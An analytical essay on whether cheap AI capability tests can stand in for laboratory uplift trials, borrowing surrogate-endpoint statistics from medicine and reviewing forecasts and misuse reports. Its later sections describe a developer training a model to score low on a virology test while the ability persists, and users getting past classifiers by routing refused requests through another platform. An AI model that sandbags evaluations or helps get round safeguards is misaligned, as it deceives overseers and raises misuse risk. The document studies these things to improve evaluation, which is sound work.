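Fleming and DeMets sum up the lesson as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. A drug can also affect survival in ways unrelated to the measurement, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important reason that surrogates fail. Anyone who judged drugs by extra beats alone could also have missed a treatment that works. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

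*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

### Prentice's criterion

In the year the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted to reserve the word for a measurement that gives a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write his main criterion as

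f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate, Z is the treatment and f is a probability distribution. In words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how the heart drugs broke this rule. Suppose 3% of patients with few extra beats die within a year, and 6% of patients with many. Suppose also that 90% of patients on a drug have few extra beats, compared with 30% on placebo. If the rule held, 3.3% of patients would die on the drug and 5.1% on placebo. In the real trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. At least some patients on a drug were therefore more likely to die than placebo patients with the same number of extra beats, which the rule excludes.

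The criterion is hard to satisfy because the surrogate has to reflect every effect the treatment has on the outcome, including through side effects. Prentice's own example is breast cancer screening, where researchers might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk of death whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

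It is also hard to show that a surrogate satisfies the criterion. Researchers would adjust for the surrogate and check whether any difference remains between the treatment groups, but a trial can easily miss a real difference, as small uplift studies do. The adjustment can also mislead, because a placebo patient with few extra heartbeats may have a healthier heart than a patient who needed a drug to get the same reading. Comparing the two undoes some of the benefit of assigning treatments at random.

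Checking the criterion in the usual way also requires the treatment to have a clear effect on the true outcome. Researchers who have established that effect no longer need a surrogate for that treatment. Buyse and colleagues encountered this problem with two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, in which the surrogate was the time until the disease got worse. Patients whose disease took longer to get worse tended to live longer, with a correlation of 0.94 after adjusting for treatment. But the treatment's effect on survival was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so strictly speaking the surrogate did not meet the criterion.

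One proposed solution was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. In the same ovarian cancer data, the estimate was 134%, but a proportion cannot exceed 100%. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002) note in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* that several authors, including Prentice, thought the criteria too strict for real situations.

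Passing validates a surrogate only for the treatments that researchers compared. Prentice expected that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs but would be unsuitable for comparing cholesterol drugs. The choice of treatment also matters when cholesterol is the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

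### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and colleagues asked a more practical question, which was how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. A single trial cannot answer this, because it supplies only one pair of effects and any number of lines pass through one point. Their method therefore has two stages. Researchers first estimate both effects in each of many trials, and then fit a line across the trials. In its simplest form, the line is

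β<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>1</sub>α<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

where α<sub>i</sub> is the effect on the surrogate in trial i, β<sub>i</sub> is the effect on the true outcome, and ε<sub>i</sub> is whatever the line fails to predict. The trial-level R<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and a value of 0 means that it gives no help.

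The trial-level R<sup>2</sup> measures how consistently treatments that delay the disease more also extend life more. A decision about a new drug depends on this relationship, which the 0.94 correlation in the ovarian cancer data does not measure. That correlation was across patients, and showed that people whose disease got worse later also died later.

Here is a small example with invented data, from six imaginary trials of cholesterol drugs.

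| Invented trial | Fall in cholesterol compared with placebo | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −2 |
| B | 10% | 3 |
| C | 15% | 2 |
| D | 20% | 8 |
| E | 25% | 7 |
| F | 30% | 12 |

The best-fitting line predicts −3.8 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, plus about 0.5 for each percentage point by which cholesterol falls. The trial-level R<sup>2</sup> is high, at 0.89, but the line's prediction for a new drug that lowers cholesterol by 15% does not rule out harm. The predicted benefit is 3.7 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.8 extra deaths to 9.3 fewer.

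Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, introduced a measure for this situation because R<sup>2</sup> is hard to interpret by itself. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a non-zero effect on the true outcome. In the invented data, the line crosses zero at a 7.6% fall in cholesterol, but the whole prediction interval is above zero only when the fall exceeds about 18.5%. A drug that lowers cholesterol by 25% passes, with a predicted benefit of between 3.0 and 14.5 deaths prevented. (For simplicity, the calculation treats the six results as exact. Real trials only estimate them, which makes the true threshold less certain.)

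The method needs many trials. Buyse and colleagues had too few for ovarian cancer, only four, so they treated each treatment centre in the two largest as a small trial. This gave them 50 units, some with as few as two patients. They also wanted the units to differ in patients and treatment regimens, because a relationship that holds across varied conditions deserves more trust than one found in a single setting.

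### Correlates of uplift

Vaccine researchers use "correlates of protection", easily measured features of the immune response, to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. SecureBio proposes finding similar "correlates of uplift" for AI, which are test results that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. A few good laboratory trials could then validate many cheap tests, which developers could run on every new model before release.

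To find a correlate, researchers would record in detail how trial participants use their models, then match the successes and failures to test questions. If one model helps people avoid a common mistake and another does not, the two should score differently on a question about that mistake. If they don't, researchers need a better question. They would also check whether the difference between two models' scores matches the difference in how much they help participants.

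The reanalysis of the cloning failures in Active Site's trial is close to a first attempt at this. But questions chosen because they explain one trial's failures may not explain the next trial's well.

The word "correlate" is open to Fleming and DeMets's objection. Virologists score higher than beginners on a good virology test and also do better in the laboratory. This doesn't show that if a model raises a beginner's score, it will also raise the beginner's success rate in the laboratory. Similarly, the link between extra heartbeats and death didn't show that suppressing the beats would save lives. Researchers would have to show that models that raise test scores more also raise laboratory success rates more.

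Prentice's criterion is of little use for validating AI benchmarks because it requires measuring the surrogate and the outcome in the same person, and benchmarks test models while laboratory trials test people. The trial-level method avoids this problem because it needs only one effect on the test and one effect in the laboratory for each model.

For AI, the threshold has to change direction, because a drug regulator wants to be confident that the benefit is above zero, while an AI developer wants to be confident that uplift is below some acceptable limit. Suppose the six pairs of invented numbers came from laboratory trials of six AI models. The first number in each pair is a model's gain in points on a written test over an old reference model, and the second is the rise in participants' success rate, in percentage points. If the acceptable limit is a rise of 10 points, the line reaches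 that limit at a test gain of about 27 points. But the upper end of the prediction interval reaches it at about 16.5, so a cautious developer would rule out danger only for models that gained less than that.

Anchoring would also help when laboratory results go out of date. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post pointed out that this happens unevenly. If a trial finds uplift from one model, a more capable successor presumably provides it too, and the question becomes whether the safeguards work. But a finding of no uplift is weak evidence about the next model, so developers would most need a reliable correlate after such a result.

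### A trial-level study of ordinary AI products

Companies that sell ordinary AI products have the same statistical problem but much more data. Before releasing a change to a chatbot, a company can run a quick automated test or a slower A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), by a Spotify researcher, uses trial-level surrogacy to examine when the quick test is enough, treating each past change to the product as the equivalent of one clinical trial.

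Schultzberg proves that Prentice's criterion and trial-level surrogacy are independent. A measurement can meet the criterion within every experiment and still be useless for predicting the effect of the next change. This can happen if a higher score leads to better results after some changes and worse results after others. A measurement can also predict the effect of the next change without meeting the criterion, so evidence for one kind of validity is not evidence for the other.

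The paper then derives a decision rule. The company releases a change if its test result is above an upper threshold, drops it if the result is below a lower threshold, and runs an A/B test if the result is in between. The thresholds keep the probability of releasing a change with no benefit, or of dropping a good one, below a limit the company chooses.

Schultzberg's main illustration assumes 200 past changes, a trial-level R<sup>2</sup> of 0.6 and an error limit of 10%. The company could then use the quick test alone to release about 14% of changes and drop about 6%. The other 80% would still need an experiment, so a moderately strong surrogate can save much less work than one might expect from its R<sup>2</sup>.

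Noise makes a good surrogate look worse than it is. When the effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome both come from noisy experiments, the observed R<sup>2</sup> is the true R<sup>2</sup> multiplied by the reliability of each measurement. In Schultzberg's illustration the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true R<sup>2</sup> of 0.6 looks like 0.24. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the known measurement error. The correction matters for uplift studies because laboratory trials have been so imprecise that even an excellent test would seem to predict their results poorly.

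Schultzberg's real data came from experiments in which the media site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline indicated what readers would get, and the true outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 comparisons, the corrected R<sup>2</sup> was only 0.023. The upper threshold was a gain of 134 points, above the largest possible gain of 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

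The reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise doesn't explain this weak result. The ratings measured clarity precisely, but clarity was almost unrelated to clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch partly to show that precision and predictive value are different, so the result is not evidence that automated tests usually fail. The experiments also compared headlines rather than versions of an AI product, and used AI only as the judge. The study is better evidence that the rule prevents action based on a bad surrogate than that anyone has found a good one.

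Two of the paper's warnings apply directly to dangerous-capability tests. The first is against mixing different kinds of change. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups. The test predicts nothing within either group, but one group has higher average effects on both the test and the outcome, so combining them produces an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.81. Schultzberg describes validating benchmarks by comparing very different models as the extreme case of this mistake. If researchers plotted models from 2023 to 2026, test scores and laboratory uplift might both rise over time and so correlate strongly. That correlation could still be useless for deciding which of two leading models is more dangerous.

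The other warning concerns AI graders, which developers use to mark short written answers. In Schultzberg's example, a new model's answers are two percentage points better than the old model's, but the grader is three points less likely to recognise a correct answer in the new model's style. The new model then appears to be 0.25 points worse. Adding more questions would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. Experts would have to mark a sample of answers from both models to detect the problem.

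### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The most immediate difficulty is the shortage of trials. SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only laboratory uplift study so far that is large enough. Participants in that trial could choose among several companies' models, so it is unclear which model's test score to pair with the result. With only two trials, a straight line fits perfectly and R<sup>2</sup> is 1 whatever the true relationship. With only the first three models in the invented example, the prediction interval would be so wide that no test score, however low, would rule out a 10-point rise in success. Even 100 past product changes can be too few. In Schultzberg's simulations with an error limit of 5%, one in five datasets of that size produced a rule that exceeded the limit.

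Researchers could divide a trial into smaller units, as Buyse and colleagues did. Active Site's trial had five tasks, and a written test could cover each of them. If AI helped people most on the tasks where it most improved their written answers, that would be some evidence that the test is a valid substitute. But the same people attempted all five tasks, so the results are not independent. The results would also only show which tasks a model helps with, and the developer needs to know which models help.

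A deeper difference is that the true outcome in medicine is the one people care about, such as death, whereas an uplift trial measures success at harmless laboratory work, which is itself a substitute for harm. Suppose a test explained 64% of the variation in laboratory uplift, which in turn explained 64% of the variation in real danger. If the test had no other connection with danger, it would explain only about 41% of the variation in danger. Nobody can measure how much of the variation in danger laboratory uplift explains, so even a test that correlated perfectly with uplift would remain a proxy for laboratory success.

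The models also change between trials. A surrogate relationship carries over to a new treatment only if the treatment belongs to the same class as the old ones, and Schultzberg calls the equivalent assumption about product changes the strongest in the paper. A model that analyses video of a beginner at work, or that runs specialised software, may help in a way that no earlier model did. As with a new class of cholesterol drug, the earlier relationship might not apply. The comparison group changes too, because search engines and other ordinary tools increasingly include AI, so the same model could show less uplift in a later trial even if it is just as helpful.

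Finally, developers could change the surrogate without changing the outcome. SecureBio warns that once test scores affect release decisions, a company could suppress its model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability continues to grow. Suppose a developer trains a model to do badly on questions resembling a known virology test, and its score falls by 20 points. A line fitted to earlier models would predict less uplift, but a user who phrased the same questions differently might get as much help as before.

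Nobody would notice such a change if developers ran laboratory trials only on models with borderline scores. Schultzberg describes the same problem in product testing, where a company that releases changes based only on test results stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a mistake. The paper's remedy is to run the full experiment anyway on a random sample of those changes. For dangerous capabilities, that would mean sometimes paying for a laboratory trial of a model that the cheap tests had already cleared. With only a few leading models a year and trials that cost about $2 million each, developers could afford some of these audits, but they might need years to run enough of them to distinguish a faulty test from chance.

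## Checking a proxy when no attack has been observed

Nobody has confirmed a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help, so researchers can't check their tests the way heart researchers did, by counting deaths. Waiting for attacks would defeat the purpose of testing, and a few years without one would provide little evidence about the risk. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would be 97% likely if the first is right and 86% likely if the second is, so that outcome would only slightly favour the lower estimate. Researchers have to use indirect evidence from forecasts, tests of whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on another, records of attempted misuse, and cyber security, where real attacks are common.

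### What forecasters think a test score means

Researchers can link a score directly to a risk by asking forecasters how likely an epidemic would be if a model reached that score. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT by early 2026.

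The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already 1.5%.

A later survey gives reason to doubt that. In a project that began in August 2025, after the o3 result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk in 2028. Their median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the earlier figure without the VCT result, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some of the 77 may not have known about the o3 result, and the group may have differed from the first in other ways. But people may also predict that a test result would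 alarm them and then discount it when it arrives.

| What forecasters had to assume | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| First survey: nothing further | 0.3% |
| First survey: AI matches the best team on VCT | 1.5% |
| First survey: AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First survey: the same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Second survey: nothing further | 0.3% |
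| Second survey: a new laboratory trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be a far more direct danger than a high score on a written test, yet the experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for it. In the second survey, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk, while in the first survey the VCT result multiplied it by five. Differences between medians can be due to chance, and the two surveys asked different people. Still, we would expect forecasters to react more strongly to more direct evidence, and these forecasters didn't.

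One possible reason is that forecasters read more into the condition than skill at virology. Someone who expects AI to match the virologists in 2031, but is told to imagine it happening in 2026, may picture AI improving much faster at everything. Part of the rise to 1.5% would then reflect that faster progress rather than help with virology. The forecast is a reason to take VCT seriously, but it doesn't show how much danger a given score adds.

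### How the forecasters did on the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial was a rare chance to check forecasts in this field against a result. The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before anyone outside the trial knew how many people had completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
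| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, and virologists least accurately. But the virologists' predicted ratio was the closest to the result, because they expected many beginners to succeed without AI. Which group did better therefore depends on whether a developer wants to know how many people could succeed or how much the model helps them. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since there were only 17 virologists.

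The trial contradicts some of these forecasts more firmly than others. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of 12%, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had little power to detect a doubling of the odds. The forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed was clearly wrong, because 27% is about twice the upper end of the plausible range.

Forecasters therefore expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a virology test, but they also expected the models of 2025 to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. Assuming that experts always underestimate AI would correct the first error and make the second worse. Both errors could come from the same assumption, that a model able to beat specialists on a virology test must be close to being useful in the laboratory.

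Participants changed their estimates of epidemic risk only slightly after learning the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants differed from one another by much more. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, but participants had by then seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

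The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median risk of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Their accuracy on the trial isn't a good reason to trust these estimates more, because predicting how many students will finish a laboratory task is different from predicting how many people want to start an epidemic. Forecasters improve when they find out that they were wrong, and they don't get that feedback on events this rare.

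A forecast is easier to check if the forecaster divides it into parts. Righetti's model uses six quantities, including how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of them would try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. A good trial can correct the estimate of how many people could make a virus, but no capability test can correct the estimate of how many would try, which Righetti puts at about 0.3 per million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. If the true figure is ten times higher, the risk from that group is also about ten times higher. He also notes that analysts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, so dividing up a forecast shows where people disagree but doesn't settle who is right.

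### Predicting one safe task from another

Researchers can check a proxy more rigorously by replacing the harmful task with a safe one. If a written cloning test cannot predict how much AI helps people with cloning in a laboratory, nobody should trust it to predict how much AI helps them with something dangerous.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a systematic way to do this, using a "task space". Each task is described by a list of numbers, one for each of its features. Their example uses 18 features, which cover the thinking involved, the knowledge and resources required, and the risk. Tasks with similar numbers are close together. Researchers would have to show that a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks before applying it to more distant ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the relationship.

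An R<sup>2</sup> of 0.25 is a low threshold. It leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the typical prediction error would be only about 13% smaller than if researchers guessed the average every time. The paper's appendix sets an even lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which is equivalent to an R<sup>2</sup> of about 0.06. A developer could meet this lower threshold with a test that is almost useless for predicting any particular model's result.

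The appendix also gives a formula for the probability that a proxy is valid, meaning that it reaches the required correlation:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>S)</sup>)

S is the similarity between the two tasks, and β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> are numbers that researchers would estimate from data. No such data exist yet, so Vaccaro and colleagues assume values of 0.75 and 1.59. In their example, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They assign the pair a similarity of 0.78, which yields an 88% probability that the proxy is valid.

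The 88% comes mostly from the assumed values. With the same values, two tasks with no similarity would still have a 68% chance of forming a valid pair, and a similarity of 1 would raise that only to 91%. The similarity measure also needs work, because doubling the weight of every feature halves the score even though the features' relative importance stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an illustration and say that the details need testing, so these problems should be fixed but don't justify abandoning the idea.

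A harder problem is that their validation procedure requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task itself. This is possible when the target is a written plan, as in the example, but not when it is an attack. Researchers can therefore check a proxy only against tasks that are safe enough to run, which always excludes the task they care about.

The two tasks in the example differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features that describe thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on all four risk features, such as how easily others would detect the work and how much harm it could do. A safe proxy has to differ from a harmful task on the risk features, because they make the task harmful. Someone working in secret may be unable to order a replacement part, ask a colleague or repeat a failed step. If those differences change how much a model helps, a relationship that holds among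 a hundred safe tasks could still fail on the harmful one.

Checking whether a proxy test predicts performance on safe tasks is therefore better for finding bad proxies than for confirming good ones. If the test fails to predict performance on a similar safe task, developers have a strong reason to stop relying on it. If it succeeds on many varied safe tasks, it more plausibly predicts performance on the harmful task too, but that remains an assumption.

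Even the first stage needs more data than anyone has published. Vaccaro and colleagues want to use a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, which is close to the trial-level method in medicine. Their table lists nine public uplift evaluations, and the data is public for only one, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

### What blocked requests can reveal

Developers can also look at what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases concerned biology that could support weapons development.

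Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarises the cases. In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Another user spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning research on bird flu. The other cases involved a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and two projects on toxins.

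None of these cases is a confirmed attempt to build a weapon. *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (The Free Press Journal) reports that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist using its models for an outright harmful purpose and did not claim that the researchers intended harm. Similar work can lead to vaccines. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of significant dual-use research linked to states that evade its access controls.

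Attempts are a poor measure of success. When Anthropic blocks a request, nobody learns whether the model's answer would have worked. Even if the request goes through, the company usually can't see what happens in the laboratory. A block also may not stop the work. In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through another company's platform, which passed refused requests on to models with looser safeguards. The platform's operator later regained access with new identities.

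The number of reported cases also depends on how good the developer is at detecting them. If 100 people a year make dangerous requests and the developer catches 5% of them, it reports five cases. If better classifiers raise that to 20%, it reports 20, although the danger has not changed. Anthropic's five published cases are also not a random sample, because the company chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes the company as finding, in a broader search, roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science.

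The records are more useful for checking a threat model than for checking a score. Most proxy tests in biology measure whether AI helps a beginner, but the cases that worried Anthropic involved working scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories. These cases support testing models with experts. Beginners may still be trying without appearing in the records, because a clumsy question may be blocked at once and never become a case study.

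The bird flu case comes closest to a check on a proxy, because a real user worked with identifiable models for weeks. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift, mainly through data analysis and study design. This fits the weaker models' lower test scores, but it is one case, and the company was judging its own product after seeing only part of the work. A stronger check would have outside biologists rate the help in many such conversations without knowing which model gave it. If models with higher scores consistently received higher ratings, that would be evidence that the scores reflect help with real projects.

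### Real cyberattacks as a check

Unlike biology, cyber security offers real cases to study, because attackers already use AI and sometimes succeed. In November 2025, Anthropic documented GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

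Test scores were a mixed warning of this. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of one benchmark's practice-network challenges, which suggested that models could already do useful parts of an intrusion. But no model completed AISI's simulated corporate network until April 2026, five months after Anthropic described the campaign. Models could therefore help with a serious attack while they were still failing that test.

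The likely reason is that real attackers don't need a model to do everything. In the operations Anthropic describes, people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. On a range that tests the model alone, an attack that needed a person to step in just once earns no credit. The upper-bound argument depends on the test being easier than a real attack, and in this respect the range was harder.

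The easier benchmark also shouldn't be credited with predicting the campaign, because after any attack someone can find a test on which models had been doing well. A score counts as a prediction only if someone said beforehand what it implied, such as "models above this level will let a small team attack many organisations at once". Researchers could register such claims and compare them with later incident reports.

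A success rate would miss some of the help. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took access credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Suppose a criminal breaks into one in ten of the companies he attacks, and AI lets him attack 500 a month instead of 100. His success rate is still 10%, but he has 50 victims a month instead of 10. A test that records only whether the task was finished would show no uplift, so cyber tests should also record time and cost.

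The cases are also relevant to the lack of defenders in practice networks. A Russian-speaking espionage group set up AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware and to rework the malware until they no longer did. Because the group used detection as feedback and kept going, a practice network that ends an attempt at the first alarm would overstate the protection these products give.

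None of this measures uplift as a trial would, because there is no control group. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible but the company's own judgement. The records also leave out attacks that used other companies' models and attacks that Anthropic missed.

A simple comparison of test scores and known misuse could wrongly suggest that more capable models are safer. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which include the strongest performers on cyber tests, and all its cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A better explanation for this pattern is that the Fable and Mythos models have stronger safeguards. Researchers would have to compare models with similar safeguards and availability, or study how much help attackers received once they had access.

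For conventional weapons, tests have followed misuse instead of predicting it. Anthropic found users developing software for rockets, drones and other such weapons, then reported six cases and published new tests of related skills alongside them. Developers can use incident records this way to find abilities they have neglected to test.

Success in predicting cyberattacks would do little to validate a virology exam. An attacker who gets bad code from a model can often run it, see the error and ask again within minutes, while a beginner growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake and not know what caused it. Researchers can use cybersecurity to test methods of checking proxies, such as registered predictions or blind ratings of real conversations, by comparing the results with what attackers achieve. Biologists could then use the same methods, but they would have to collect their own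 evidence about whether their tests predict anything.
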